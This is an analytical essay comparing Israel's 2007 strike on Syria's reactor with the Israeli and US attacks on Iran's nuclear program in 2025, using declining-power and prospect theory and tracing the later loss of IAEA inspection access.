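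Israel publicly took responsibility for the strike in March 2018. Inspectors got full access only after Assad fell in late 2024. On 17 July 2026, Syria's new government sent the IAEA a letter disclosing undeclared nuclear material, and in August inspectors saw stores of uranium metal and graphite, according to Ya Libnan's *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026).

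The following month the IAEA reported 73 tonnes of natural uranium, including 55 tonnes of fuel rods, and a plant for making fuel. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said the reactor had been almost complete and needed only fuel, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deir ez-Zor Reactor Was Almost Complete*.

In 2007 the CIA had found no source of fuel for the reactor. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*, written after the 2008 briefing, described how Syria's known work toward making fuel had never advanced beyond the laboratory. In 2011 Lewis wondered whether officials had privately believed that Syria could not get fuel, which would have made waiting safer. If so, they were wrong about Syria's ability to make it. Press accounts of the findings don't give a date for when Syria made the rods. The date matters a great deal because if most of them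 were ready by September 2007, the deadline was at least as close as Olmert feared.

The finds do not establish what the reactor was for. Grossi called the design highly efficient at producing material for nuclear weapons but said he could not judge the old government's intentions, according to Shorouk News' *IAEA Director*. Press reports of the finds mention no reprocessing plant.

### Stakes and exposure

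Declining-power theory can explain why the two governments acted differently by looking at what each stood to lose. Syria borders Israel, and its missiles could already reach the whole country with chemical warheads. Israel told Washington that it considered a Syrian nuclear capability an existential threat. For the United States, a Syrian bomb would have been a dangerous case of proliferation, but not a threat to its survival. The United States also had more to lose from another war, with troops already fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan.

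In the earlier now-or-never example, a bomb would do 100 units of harm and a strike 10, so attacking was worthwhile once the chance of a real weapons program passed about 11 percent. If the bomb would do the United States only 30 units of harm, the threshold rises to 37 percent. If fear of a third war also doubles the expected harm from a strike, the threshold rises to 74 percent. Bush could therefore demand far more evidence than Olmert and be just as rational.

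Bush also had good reason to expect Israel to attack if he did not. Olmert had told him so, and Hayden was "pretty comfortable" that it would. Suppose the harm from a Syrian weapons program is still 30 and the harm to the United States from attacking is still 10, with an 80 percent chance that Israel attacks and a 90 percent chance that either country's attack works. Even if Syria certainly had a weapons program, the United States would expect to lose 8.4 by leaving the attack to Israel and 13 by carrying it out. Bush never asked Olmert to hold back, and an Israeli general told Makovsky that Olmert took this as approval. The American refusal is therefore poor evidence of what Washington would have done if nobody else had been willing to strike.

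Olmert had no such fallback after 13 July. Israel attacked about a month after Syria finished the cooling system, roughly when declining-power theory predicts. The dispute with Barak also fits the theory, since it was largely about how long Israel could wait to strike and how ready it would be for a war.

### Did the Lebanon war change how Olmert saw the risk?

The rival explanation is that the two leaders judged the choice from different reference points. *When risky decisions are not surprising*, a study in *Cooperation and Conflict*, applies prospect theory to Olmert's decision to go to war a year earlier. On 12 July 2006 Hezbollah fighters crossed the border, killed three Israeli soldiers and kidnapped two. Israel retaliated, and the fighting lasted 34 days. A government commission later blamed Olmert for a hasty and irresponsible decision. The study argues instead that his framing of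 the situation largely determined his choice, and that going to war was consistent with loss aversion.

Part of this reasoning carries over to 2007. Olmert committed himself to destroying the reactor on the day he saw the photographs, before planners had worked out how. He later testified that he knew then that "nothing would be the same again." This suggests he had already ruled out accepting the new situation, and the months of discussion that followed were mostly about who should strike, when and how.

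Loss aversion explains Olmert's next steps less well. It is most useful for explaining why someone takes a bad gamble, and Olmert spent six months improving the odds of this one. He tried to get the United States to carry out the strike, consulted his rivals, chose the smaller air strike and gave Assad an excuse not to respond. By September he had a plan that was likely to work and a plausible argument that Syria would not respond. Given how much harm Israel expected from a Syrian bomb, a leader with no particular loss aversion could have made the same choice.

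Olmert seems unlikely to have risked the strike to regain the popularity he lost over Lebanon in 2006. A successful raid might have restored it, but he chose a plan that prevented him from taking public credit, and his poll numbers never recovered.

Israeli leaders also drew different conclusions from the Lebanon war. Barak wanted to delay the strike because he feared another war like it. Olmert thought the war had deterred Hezbollah, which had not openly fired on Israel since. These different forecasts could explain their disagreement even if both men had the same attitude toward loss.

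Bush's decision is harder for prospect theory to explain. If he still compared his position with the one he held before the Iraq war went wrong, the theory suggests he should have been more willing to gamble, yet he became more cautious. A defender of the theory could reply that his advisers saw a strike as a sure loss, because it would start a third Middle Eastern war, and diplomacy as the gamble. Eliot Cohen, then counselor at the State Department, remembered many officials thinking that way. But they also expected Assad to retaliate, while Dagan did not. Because the two governments disagreed about how likely a war was, comparing their choices cannot isolate the effect of a reference point.

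## Israel and Iran's nuclear program, 2002 to 13 June 2025

Israel bombed Syria's reactor six months after seeing photographs of it, but knew about Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz for more than twenty years before bombing it. During those years Israeli leaders considered a strike several times, but doubtful generals, nervous ministers or an American president stopped them. An explanation of the attack on 13 June 2025 should also explain why Israel did not attack earlier.

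### From Natanz to Stuxnet

American, British and Israeli intelligence services discovered Natanz in 2002. Iran had built it with help from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the father of Pakistan's atomic bomb. The Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman reported in *Will Israel Attack Iran?* (The New York Times, 2012) that some Israeli officials wanted to bomb the site at once. Prime Minister Ariel Sharon, who had backed the Osirak raid, did not authorize an attack. Instead, the information reached an Iranian opposition group, which made it public, and IAEA inspectors then visited the site.

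In 2004 Sharon told Meir Dagan, the head of Mossad, to stop the program and gave him almost unlimited money. Faulty parts, computer viruses and exploding transformers then damaged Iran's centrifuges, and assassins killed several scientists. Israel never admitted to the killings. Dagan believed that sabotage, sanctions and political pressure together had set the program back several times. His critics in military intelligence replied that Iran kept repairing the damage and replacing the scientists.

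Israel also prepared to attack from the air. *Restraining an Ally* (Sobelman 2018), which draws on interviews with former Israeli and American officials, reports that in May 2008 Bush refused Olmert's request for approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites. Robert Gates advised Bush to refuse Israel's requests for weapons as well, because granting any of them would signal support for an attack. In June more than a hundred Israeli aircraft took part in an exercise, and the fighters flew 862 nautical miles, two more than the distance from their base to Natanz. Worry about an Israeli strike helped persuade the United States to join Israel in Stuxnet, a cyberattack on the centrifuges at Natanz.

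### Barak's zone of immunity

In 2009 President Barack Obama revealed that Iran was building a second enrichment plant, at Fordow, deep under a mountain near Qom. Two years later Ehud Barak, who had stayed on as defense minister under Benjamin Netanyahu, warned that in about nine months Iran would enter a "zone of immunity". He meant that Iran would have spread so much equipment, material and expertise among protected sites that an attack could no longer delay the program much. As with Osirak, Israel's deadline for an attack would therefore come well before Iran had a bomb.

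In January 2012 Israel estimated that it had about nine months left to strike effectively and that the United States, with its heavier bombs, had about fifteen. Leon Panetta, the US defense secretary, told Barak that Israel could give Iran only "a black eye", while the United States could "deliver the knockout punch". The two governments also disagreed about what to prevent. Israel wanted to stop Iran from becoming able to make a bomb quickly at sites that Israel could not destroy, whereas Obama wanted to stop it from actually making one.

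Washington asked Israel to wait and trust the United States to act if necessary. Barak doubted that any president could make such a promise. "There are no future contracts in statesmanship," he told Obama in 2012. This was the commitment problem again, this time between allies, because even if Obama was sincere, he could not bind himself or his successor to start a war.

Barak was less consistent about how long the American option would last. In January 2012 he told Bergman that within a year even an American surgical attack would no longer significantly delay the program. He later wrote that by 2012 the Americans had heavy precision munitions that Israel "couldn't dream of". He had a reason to make the American deadline sound close, because a president who thought he had years would feel little pressure to act.

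### Three plans, no strike

In 2015, Israeli television broadcast recordings, made for a biography, in which Barak described the planning. The Jewish Journal reported that he had tried to prevent the broadcast, but he told CNN that the recording was authentic, according to a report carried by Gant News.

By Ehud Barak's account, he and Netanyahu wanted to strike Iran in 2010, 2011 and 2012. In 2010 the army, under Gabi Ashkenazi, said it lacked the necessary capabilities. In 2011 Ashkenazi's successor, Benny Gantz, said it had them, so Netanyahu took the plan to a group of eight senior ministers. Moshe Ya'alon and Yuval Steinitz, two of the more hawkish members, objected that Israel might suffer too many losses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel abuzz over reports that attacks on Iran were planned, abandoned* (2015). In 2012 the plan clashed with a joint exercise with the United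 States, which Israel did not want to implicate.

Barak recalled seeing Steinitz and Ya'alon "melting" as they discussed the plan, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Ehud Barak*. Without them, he and Netanyahu had no majority among the eight and felt they could not take the plan to the full cabinet. Steinitz and Ya'alon both questioned Barak's account, according to CBN's *Former Israeli DM*. If Barak was right, Ya'alon's public statements were a poor guide to how he would vote. In January 2012 Ya'alon told Bergman that Israel's policy was to stop Iran's program "in one way or another".

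The heads of Mossad, military intelligence and the domestic security service opposed a strike in 2011 too. That January, three days before he retired, Dagan had told a group of journalists that an attack could delay the program for a limited time but not end it. He said it would also start a war with Hezbollah and Hamas, and perhaps Syria, in which missiles would fall on Israeli cities, and that he knew of no solution to that.

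Israelis disagreed about how long a strike would delay Iran's nuclear program. Israel believed the strike its air force was preparing for would set Iran back three to five years. Rafi Eitan, a veteran Mossad officer and former minister (not the general who supported the Osirak raid), recalled that when he heard an estimate of three years at a cabinet discussion, he replied, "Not even three months," because Iran would rebuild the entrances to its underground sites. Two ministers with the same attitude toward risk could therefore vote differently if one believed the air force and the other believed Eitan.

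### Were Netanyahu and Barak bluffing?

Sobelman argues that Israel created a war scare so that the United States would impose harsher sanctions and commit to using force. In 2011 Netanyahu ordered Mossad to be ready for an attack within 15 days. Tamir Pardo, who had replaced Dagan, later wondered whether the order was a signal to Washington. He thought that if there was a deception, at most two people knew. Barak said afterward that the preparations were "all real, which doesn't necessarily mean that we would have done it."

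The Obama administration could not risk assuming that Israel was bluffing. American intelligence agencies watched Israeli air bases and tracked moonless nights. Senior officials visited Israel every few weeks, partly because they expected Israel not to attack around the time of a visit. "You buy yourself three weeks at a time," the American ambassador, Daniel Shapiro, recalled. Michael Hayden thought many officials would see an Israeli raid as an attempt to draw the United States into a war with Iran.

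Obama neither approved an Israeli attack nor promised an American one, but Israel got some of what it wanted. The United States sanctioned Iran's central bank and its oil exports, which eventually fell by 60 percent. William Burns, then deputy secretary of state, thought Israeli pressure had brought the sanctions forward by perhaps a year. The Pentagon also sped up work on the Massive Ordnance Penetrator, a 30,000-pound bomb for buried targets. In September 2012 Barak privately told a confidant of Obama that he no longer favored a strike. Netanyahu then told the UN that Iran would reach the critical stage the following spring or summer.

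Israel had let its announced deadline pass. Declining-power theory can explain this if too few Israeli leaders believed a strike would gain enough time to justify a war. The American bombs also made missing the deadline less risky, even for someone who shared some of Barak's doubts about American promises. Prospect theory can explain it too, if Ya'alon and Steinitz saw deaths from missiles as a certain loss and an Iranian bomb as only a possible one. Barak's account shows that they worried about casualties but not how likely they thought an Iranian bomb was.

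### What the 2015 agreement changed

Israel's preparations during the war scare also made diplomacy more urgent, according to Burns, who helped start secret talks between the United States and Iran. The talks led to the 2015 nuclear agreement, which Netanyahu called a "historic mistake".

Under the agreement, Iran could keep 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67 percent. That much gas contains about 7 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of the amount the IAEA considers enough to make a bomb possible, and it would still need much further enrichment. Iran sent most of its existing stock to Russia. It also agreed to convert its reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium.

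These limits made waiting much safer for Israel, because Iran would need longer to produce fuel for a bomb and inspectors would be more likely to notice if it tried. Shipping the uranium abroad also eased the commitment problem. But many of the limits were temporary, and Iran kept its scientists and its tunnels. A government that feared what Iran would do in ten or fifteen years could still want to strike, although it no longer had to do so soon.

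President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and Iran's progress then accelerated, according to Berenji. The Saudi Gazette reported that Iran retaliated by breaking more and more of the agreement's limits from 2019.

Sabotage no longer seemed to help. *Attacking Iran's Nuclear Program* (Eisenstadt 2025), published three months before the Israeli attack, describes how Iran responded to a series of earlier attacks. After assassins killed the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, Iran raised its enrichment level to 20 percent. After an explosion at Natanz damaged or destroyed thousands of centrifuges in April 2021, Iran raised the level to 60 percent and installed more advanced machines. After a drone hit a centrifuge factory at Karaj in June 2021, Iran refused to repair the IAEA's damaged cameras and moved production to more secure underground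 sites.

Eisenstadt thinks that covert action had reached diminishing returns by then and may have become counterproductive. The sequence suggests that Israel could no longer expect to delay the program much through sabotage. It does not prove that sabotage caused each advance, since Iran was already abandoning the agreement and may have wanted an excuse. Each advance also reduced what bombing could achieve, because more of the enrichment work was already done, in uranium that Iran could move.

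### How Iran became easier to attack

On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Over the next fourteen months Israel went to war with Hamas and Hezbollah and exchanged fire directly with Iran. By the end of 2024 Israel had greatly reduced most of the dangers that Dagan had listed in 2011.

Hezbollah had been the largest of them. Yoav Gallant, then Israel's defense minister, claimed that airstrikes on 23 September 2024 destroyed about 80 percent of its long-range missiles. Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, the same month. Hezbollah's losses contributed to Assad's overthrow in December, which removed the risk that his government would join a war on Iran's side.

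Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel in April and October 2024, but few got through Israeli and allied defenses. On 26 October Israel struck back and destroyed the radars of five S-300 air-defense batteries, four of them around Tehran. It also hit twelve mixers that Iran used to make solid rocket fuel. Eisenstadt reports that the damage to the mixers cut Iran's production from two missiles a day to one a week. Israel expected Iran to restore its air defenses and missile production within a year or two, but rebuilding Hezbollah and Iran's other allied groups could take much longer.

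Dagan's other objection, that an attack could only delay the program, still applied. Eisenstadt writes that Fordow is 250 to 300 feet underground and that Iran was building a suspected enrichment plant near Natanz more than 300 feet down, possibly too deep for any existing conventional bomb to reach. He warned that even if Israel destroyed Iran's enriched uranium as thoroughly as it had destroyed Hezbollah's missiles, Iran could still have enough for two or three bombs.

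### What the agencies knew in June 2025

In a video released on 13 June, Netanyahu said that Iran had recently begun taking steps to turn its enriched uranium into weapons and could have a bomb within a year, perhaps within months.

The public findings of other agencies were less alarming. The IAEA said in its 31 May report that it had "no credible indications" of an ongoing, undeclared structured nuclear program. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* notes that US intelligence also found that Iran was not pursuing a weapons program.

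The same IAEA report concluded that three sites had belonged to a secret program that lasted until the early 2000s and that some of the work there had used undeclared nuclear material. Much of this was old, but the conclusions were more definitive than before, according to The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* emphasizes that the agency had for the first time directly linked four sites under investigation to nuclear material missing in Iran. Iran's official reply, the Permanent Mission of Iran's *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General*, claimed that the lack of evidence of diversion confirmed that the program was peaceful.

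On 9 June 2025, Rafael Grossi told the IAEA's board that the agency could not ignore Iran's stock of over 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and that he could not offer assurance that Iran's nuclear program was exclusively peaceful (IAEA, 2025). Three days later the board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance. The resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), stated that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material to weapons. It also supported the ongoing talks between the United States and Iran on a new agreement. Iran responded to the vote by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges at Fordow, DW reported.

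The Israeli, American and IAEA statements conflict less than they seem to. Scientists can do research that shortens the path to a bomb before their leaders decide to build one. Eisenstadt had written in March that Iran was believed to be doing such research at a building in Parchin, which Israel bombed in October 2024. Such research would fit both Netanyahu's claim that Iran had recently taken steps toward a weapon and the American view that it was not building one. The IAEA could report only on the evidence it had, and Iran had restricted the agency's access.

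But research of this kind would not show that Iran was about to build a bomb. If Netanyahu meant that Iran had decided to build one, US intelligence disagreed with him. His figure of a few months to a year is more plausible as an estimate of how quickly Iran could build a bomb if it chose to, like the CIA's estimate in about 1979 of how fast Iraq could get one by rushing.

### The attack of 13 June

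Patrick Sullivan, writing for the Modern War Institute hours after the attack began, listed its targets as senior military leaders, nuclear scientists, enrichment facilities and missile production. The attack killed Mohammad Bagheri, the chief of staff of Iran's armed forces; Hossein Salami, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards; and Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, a nuclear scientist who had survived a bomb on his car in 2010.

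Israel had bombed a single reactor at Osirak and another in Syria. Sullivan thought the much broader attack on Iran made more sense as part of Israel's campaign against Iran and its allies since 7 October than as a preventive strike on a nuclear program. He suggested that the nuclear issue might have been a way for Israel to settle its longer conflict with Iran, and cited Netanyahu's message to the Iranian people that "the day of your liberation is near."

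The target list is also consistent with the narrower aim of stopping the nuclear program. Killing commanders and destroying missile plants weakens retaliation, so a government that cared only about the nuclear program would still have had reason to do both. Eisenstadt had described this kind of broad attack in March. Netanyahu's appeal to the Iranian people is harder to explain this way, although a new government might also have ended the program, which is why Dagan had made regime change part of his strategy against it.

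In 2012 Barak told Bergman that Israel should attack only if it could do serious damage and withstand the response, had at least tacit American support, and had run out of alternatives. Israel had a better case on the first two conditions in 2025, since Iran was weaker and Trump would send American bombers nine days into the war. Its case on the third was weak because, as Sullivan points out, another round of US-Iranian talks was due that weekend.

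The IAEA vote gave Israel a useful justification for the attack, but it cannot have been the reason, because the operation must have taken months to prepare. UN Geneva's *Atomic watchdog says Iran not complying nuclear safeguards* (2025) mentions talk of an impending Israeli attack at the time of the vote. At most, the vote and Iran's response affected which day Israel attacked.

### A closing window and a temporary opportunity

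Sullivan quotes Israeli military officials as saying that they were "in the window of strategic opportunities". Israel had two reasons not to wait. Iran was digging deeper and accumulating more enriched uranium, so a later strike could achieve less. Iran and its allies were also unusually weak, and a strike after they recovered would risk stronger retaliation.

A variation on the earlier strike-or-wait example shows how they combine. Suppose an Iranian bomb would do Israel 100 units of harm. A strike would do it 30 units if Iran's allies and missile force are strong, and 10 if they are weak. The strike has a 60 percent chance of success now, but only 30 percent if Iran buries more of its program. As before, *q* is the chance that diplomacy ends the program while Israel waits.

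| Situation | Expected loss from striking now | Expected loss from striking later | Strike now if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing window only | 30 + 40 = 70 | 30 + 70 = 100 | 30 percent |
| Temporary opportunity only | 10 + 40 = 50 | 30 + 40 = 70 | 29 percent |
| Both | 10 + 40 = 50 | 30 + 70 = 100 | 50 percent |

A government that gave diplomacy a 40 percent chance of success would wait if it faced only one of these pressures and strike if it faced both. The first row resembles Barak's argument in 2011, and the last resembles Israel's position in 2025. Israel's leaders could therefore have chosen differently in 2011 and 2025 even if their fear of an Iranian bomb and their willingness to take risks had not grown.

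Iran's weakness may also have made diplomacy more promising, because a government that cannot protect its nuclear sites has more reason to bargain them away. If this raised the chance of a deal from 40 to 55 percent, waiting would again be the better choice in the example, even with both pressures. Israel could reject this argument if it expected Iran to break a deal once it recovered.

Israel had caused much of Iran's military weakness and could try to prolong it by bombing radars and missile plants again. It had no similar way to stop Iran from tunneling, but a verified agreement could have done so, at least at known sites. If the opportunity created by Iran's weakness was the main reason for attacking in 2025, then no nuclear agreement that Iran was likely to sign would have satisfied Israel for long, because Iran would still have recovered its ability to retaliate.

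The timing does not settle which reason mattered more. Israel attacked less than eight months after destroying Iran's air-defense radars, which it expected Iran to need a year or two to repair, and this fits a temporary opportunity. But Iran was also building the deeper site, accumulating enriched uranium, and producing missiles that could have made a later war more damaging for Israel, which fits a closing window. Evidence that Israeli planners had a completion date for the deeper site and moved the attack when that date changed would suggest that the closing window mattered more, while evidence that they worked from a date for the return of Iran's air defenses would suggest that the opportunity did.

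### Did 7 October make leaders more willing to gamble?

The loss-aversion reading starts from the Hamas attack, which took away a sense of security that Israelis regarded as normal. Their leaders may have been willing to gamble to get it back. *The Risk and Reward of Preventive Strikes Against Iran* (Eisenstadt, 2025) called the Israeli and American strikes "a major gamble" that upended a dangerous status quo. On this reading, the danger of missiles deterred ministers in 2011 but not in 2025, because by then they had come to see waiting as a loss.

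One interpretation is that Israel attacked because it calculated that its odds were much better than in 2011. Israeli ministers then feared a combined attack by Iran and a fully armed Hezbollah. By 2025, Hezbollah had lost most of its missiles, and Israel's defenses had twice stopped most of an Iranian barrage. Attacking Iran's deeply buried nuclear sites also looks less desperate if Israel expected the United States to join with its heavier bombs.

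If Netanyahu and Barak really meant to attack Iran in 2010 to 2012, Netanyahu was willing to take the risk more than a decade before 7 October. The change that led to the 2025 attack would then have been among the ministers, generals and Americans who had held him back. If he was bluffing, he changed his mind later, and loss aversion is a more useful explanation.

Israel's actions in 2024 suggest that better odds at least played a part. When Israel first struck Iran in April, only six months after the 7 October attack, it destroyed one air-defense radar near the nuclear sites but left the sites alone. In October it hit air defenses, missile plants and the building at Parchin, but not the main enrichment plants. It attacked those only after it had weakened Iran's defenses. A greater willingness to take risks may have contributed, but it wasn't enough to make Israel attack the plants while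 the odds were worse.

The Hamas attack could also have changed Israeli leaders' forecasts without making them more loss-averse, just as the Holocaust may have shaped Begin's forecasts. Israeli intelligence had failed to warn of the attack, so the leaders had reason to be less confident that they would notice in time if Iran decided to build a bomb.

The best evidence would be estimates and votes from both periods. If planners forecast far fewer casualties in 2025 than the number that alarmed Steinitz and Ya'alon in 2011, better odds could explain why ministers agreed. If the forecasts were similar, and so were the expected delay and the prospects for diplomacy, their agreement would suggest a change in the risks they would accept. Earlier military plans would also help. A 2022 plan that recommended attacking once Hezbollah and Iran's air defenses had been crippled would suggest that Israel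 was following a standard it had set before October 2023.

Other Israeli decisions could help test the loss-aversion reading. Evidence that leaders became more willing after 7 October to approve risky operations whose chances of success had not improved would support it, provided they had not also come to think inaction more dangerous. American policy is a weaker test. The United States refused to support an attack in 2008 and 2012 but joined one in 2025, without having suffered the loss that Israel had. That suggests Iran's weakness changed the calculation for both countries, but the United States also had a different president.

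## The US strikes of 22 June 2025 and Iran's program since

Israel opened its campaign against Iran without a good way to destroy Fordow. The plant's centrifuges were 250 to 300 feet inside a mountain, and the heaviest bunker-busting bombs that Israeli fighters carry weigh about 5,000 pounds. Israel could have collapsed the entrances or cut off the electricity, but either would probably have left centrifuges that Iran could dig out and restart. It could also have sent commandos, but soldiers could have been killed or captured in a raid so deep inside Iran.

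The United States had the Massive Ordnance Penetrator, a 30,000-pound bomb that the Pentagon had sped up work on during the war scare of 2012, and the B-2, the only bomber equipped to drop it in combat. A single bomb probably could not reach Fordow's halls, since public estimates usually put its penetration at about 200 feet. After studying the problem for years, American planners decided to drop several bombs, one after another, down the plant's ventilation shafts.

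### What Netanyahu offered Trump

Netanyahu had wanted American help from the start. The New York Times reported in April 2025 that Israel had drawn up plans to attack Iran as early as May. Almost all of them needed US help, both to succeed and to protect Israel from retaliation. Trump chose to negotiate first but kept a military option open. Talks opened on 12 April and stalled over whether Iran could enrich uranium at all. On 10 June General Michael Kurilla, who commanded US forces in the Middle East, told Congress that he had given the president a wide range of options.

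When Israel attacked three days later, the administration said that Israel had acted alone. On 19 June Trump announced that he would decide within two weeks whether to join the attack, and US bombers struck on 22 June.

In the spring, Netanyahu had been asking for American help to start a war with Iran while its commanders were alive and its missile force was largely intact. By late June, Israel was already winning the war in the air, and he needed one American raid on a target Israel could not reach. Israel's military claimed on 16 June that it controlled the skies over Tehran and had destroyed about a third of Iran's missile launchers. Israel had an interest in making an American raid look safe, but the raid supported the claim of air control. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said afterward that no Iranian fighters had flown and that he knew of no shots fired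 at the bombers on their way in.

More than 125 aircraft took part in the strikes. Seven B-2 bombers flew for 18 hours from Missouri while others headed west over the Pacific as decoys. Early on 22 June, the seven dropped fourteen bunker-penetrating bombs, twelve on Fordow and two on Natanz. The crews aimed six bombs at each of two shafts at Fordow. The first was meant to break the concrete with which Iran had capped the shaft, and those that followed were meant to fall through and explode near the centrifuge halls. A submarine fired more than two dozen Tomahawk cruise missiles at buildings in Isfahan, where Iran converted uranium from one chemical form to another.

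The United States did not drop bunker-busting bombs on the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran kept much of its most enriched uranium. Caine reportedly told senators that the tunnels were too deep for the bombs to work, which meant it was already too late for the United States to destroy that part of the program by bombing.

Iran responded on 23 June by firing missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, after giving advance notice. A ceasefire began the next day.

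### A strike by a country that was not in danger

An Iranian bomb would not have threatened the survival of the United States, but declining-power theory can still explain the raid if the expected harm to the United States from attacking had fallen far enough. As in the Syrian example, suppose a bomb would do the United States 30 units of harm and bombing Fordow would remove 60 percent of the danger. If attacking would do 15 units of harm, it is worthwhile only when the chance of Iran getting a bomb without the attack is above 83 percent. If Israel's campaign has reduced the harm from attacking to 5 units, the threshold falls to 28 percent.

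Israel's campaign probably also made an Iranian bomb more likely, at least if it left Fordow intact. Iran would then have kept its best-protected plant and most of its enriched uranium, and would have had a new reason to want a weapon. By attacking first, Netanyahu changed what the United States stood to gain from attacking, whether or not he intended to. Trump could therefore have judged in April that the danger did not justify a war and in June that it justified a raid, without becoming more willing to take risks.

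In Fearon's version of the theory, a state fights to avoid being coerced later. The United States might have feared that a nuclear-armed Iran would use its position on the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for about a fifth of the world's oil, to extract concessions. This explanation looks less persuasive since Iran blocked the strait in 2026 without having a bomb.

Prospect theory's prediction depends on how Trump saw the first nine days. If he counted Israel's successes as a gain already in hand, he should have risked them only at very good odds. By Tversky and Kahneman's functions, a person prefers a sure gain of 50 to a 70 percent chance of 100, even though the gamble is worth 70 on average. But Trump had also promised for years that Iran would never get a bomb. If he measured from that promise, leaving Fordow intact was a loss, and he should have accepted worse odds.

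No public record shows how Trump framed the decision. He acted fairly cautiously: he waited until Israel had weakened Iran's defenses, limited the attack to one night, and announced a ceasefire within two days. An attack was by then expected to be less dangerous, which explains this pattern without assuming he had any special attitude toward losses.

### How much the bombs destroyed

Trump said on the night of the raid that it had "obliterated" Iran's main enrichment sites. Over the next ten days, estimates of how long it had delayed Iran's program ranged from months to many years.

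| Source | Date in 2025 | Estimate | Stated confidence or basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm | Leaked 24 June | A delay of a few months | Preliminary, with low confidence |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June | A delay of many years, which could last if Iran gets no access to nuclear material | Its own assessment, with no level of confidence |
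| CIA | 25 June | Severe damage, with key plants that Iran would need years to rebuild | "Credible" intelligence, some from a source that had proved reliable before |
| IAEA | 29 June | Severe but not total damage; Iran could enrich again within months | Grossi's judgment, without access to the bombed sites |
| Pentagon | 2 July | A delay of one to two years, probably closer to two | Assessments within the department |

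Several of these estimates are about different things. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, was describing how long Iran would need to replace its large plants, which could take years. Grossi was describing how soon it could have a few cascades running somewhere, which could take only months. The Defense Intelligence Agency's low confidence is unsurprising, because its analysts were writing within days of an attack on halls that nobody outside Iran could enter.

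Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, attacked the press for publicizing the leaked assessment. In August he dismissed the agency's director, citing a loss of confidence. The dismissal is a reason to treat later official estimates with some caution, since analysts had seen that a director could be fired after an unwelcome one.

The delay of many years described in the Israeli statement depended on keeping Iran away from nuclear material, which Iran already had.

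The physical damage is now less disputed than the length of the delay. The Korea Times' *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, a summary from October 2026, lists three enrichment plants that were running before the attacks. The bombing destroyed the one above ground at Natanz and at least badly damaged the other two, at Natanz and Fordow. Not even Israel claims that Iran is enriching uranium now. Just before the Israeli attack, Iran told the IAEA about a fourth plant, at Isfahan. Diplomats say it is in the tunnels there, which the bombing left largely unharmed. The agency does not know the plant's condition or whether it holds any nuclear material.

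Bombing did even less damage to Iran's expertise. Israel killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists in June 2025, but Iran had trained specialists for decades and had many others who already knew how to build and run centrifuges. Ellie Geranmayeh, an Iran expert at the European Council on Foreign Relations, said in August 2026 that "the capability is largely still there", according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026).

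### The uranium that survived

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent when the bombing began. About 42 kilograms of uranium at that level contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the agency's threshold for a possible bomb. The stock was therefore enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency believed "a bit more than 200 kg" remained in the Isfahan tunnels, with some at Natanz. The Isfahan amount would be nearly enough for five bombs. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Isfahan held between 265 and 287 kilograms, enough for six, and that as much as 80 kilograms might be at Fordow, Ynet reports. If Fordow held the full 80, that would have left 74 to 96 kilograms at Natanz. The 440-kilogram estimate is for the whole country, though some accounts place all of it at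 Isfahan.

The uranium is a gas in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so workers who could reach it would not need heavy equipment to move it. American intelligence agencies reportedly think Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow access point. The agencies watch the site constantly, which makes removing the cylinders risky but possible.

Iran would need few centrifuges to finish enriching its uranium to weapons grade. At the rate Goldston calculated, a single cascade could produce enough for five bombs in about four months. Nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges survive or where they are.

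The IAEA had already lost track of the centrifuges when the 2015 agreement collapsed, so the bombing caused only part of this gap in knowledge. But inspectors still had access to Iran's declared enrichment plants and could measure the uranium until 13 June 2025, and after that they could no longer do either.

### How inspection ended

Days after the ceasefire, Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. The president signed the law on 2 July 2025, and the inspectors left that week. World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation* describes the agreement on practical steps for resuming inspections that Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed in Cairo in September. Grossi told the IAEA board that inspectors had regained partial access by 19 November, returning to many of the facilities that the attacks had not touched.

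Inspectors never got back into the bombed sites. The UN restored its old sanctions on Iran in late September 2025, over Iranian objections. On 20 November the IAEA board adopted a resolution demanding information about Iran's enriched uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement on inspections void. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" under the threat of further attack.

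The IAEA lost most of its remaining access after the second war began. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) reports that between late February and early June inspectors visited only the power reactor at Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel of little use for weapons. The IAEA is supposed to verify highly enriched uranium every month. In June 2026 it told member states that it could not provide any information on the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's stock, or say whether enrichment had stopped.

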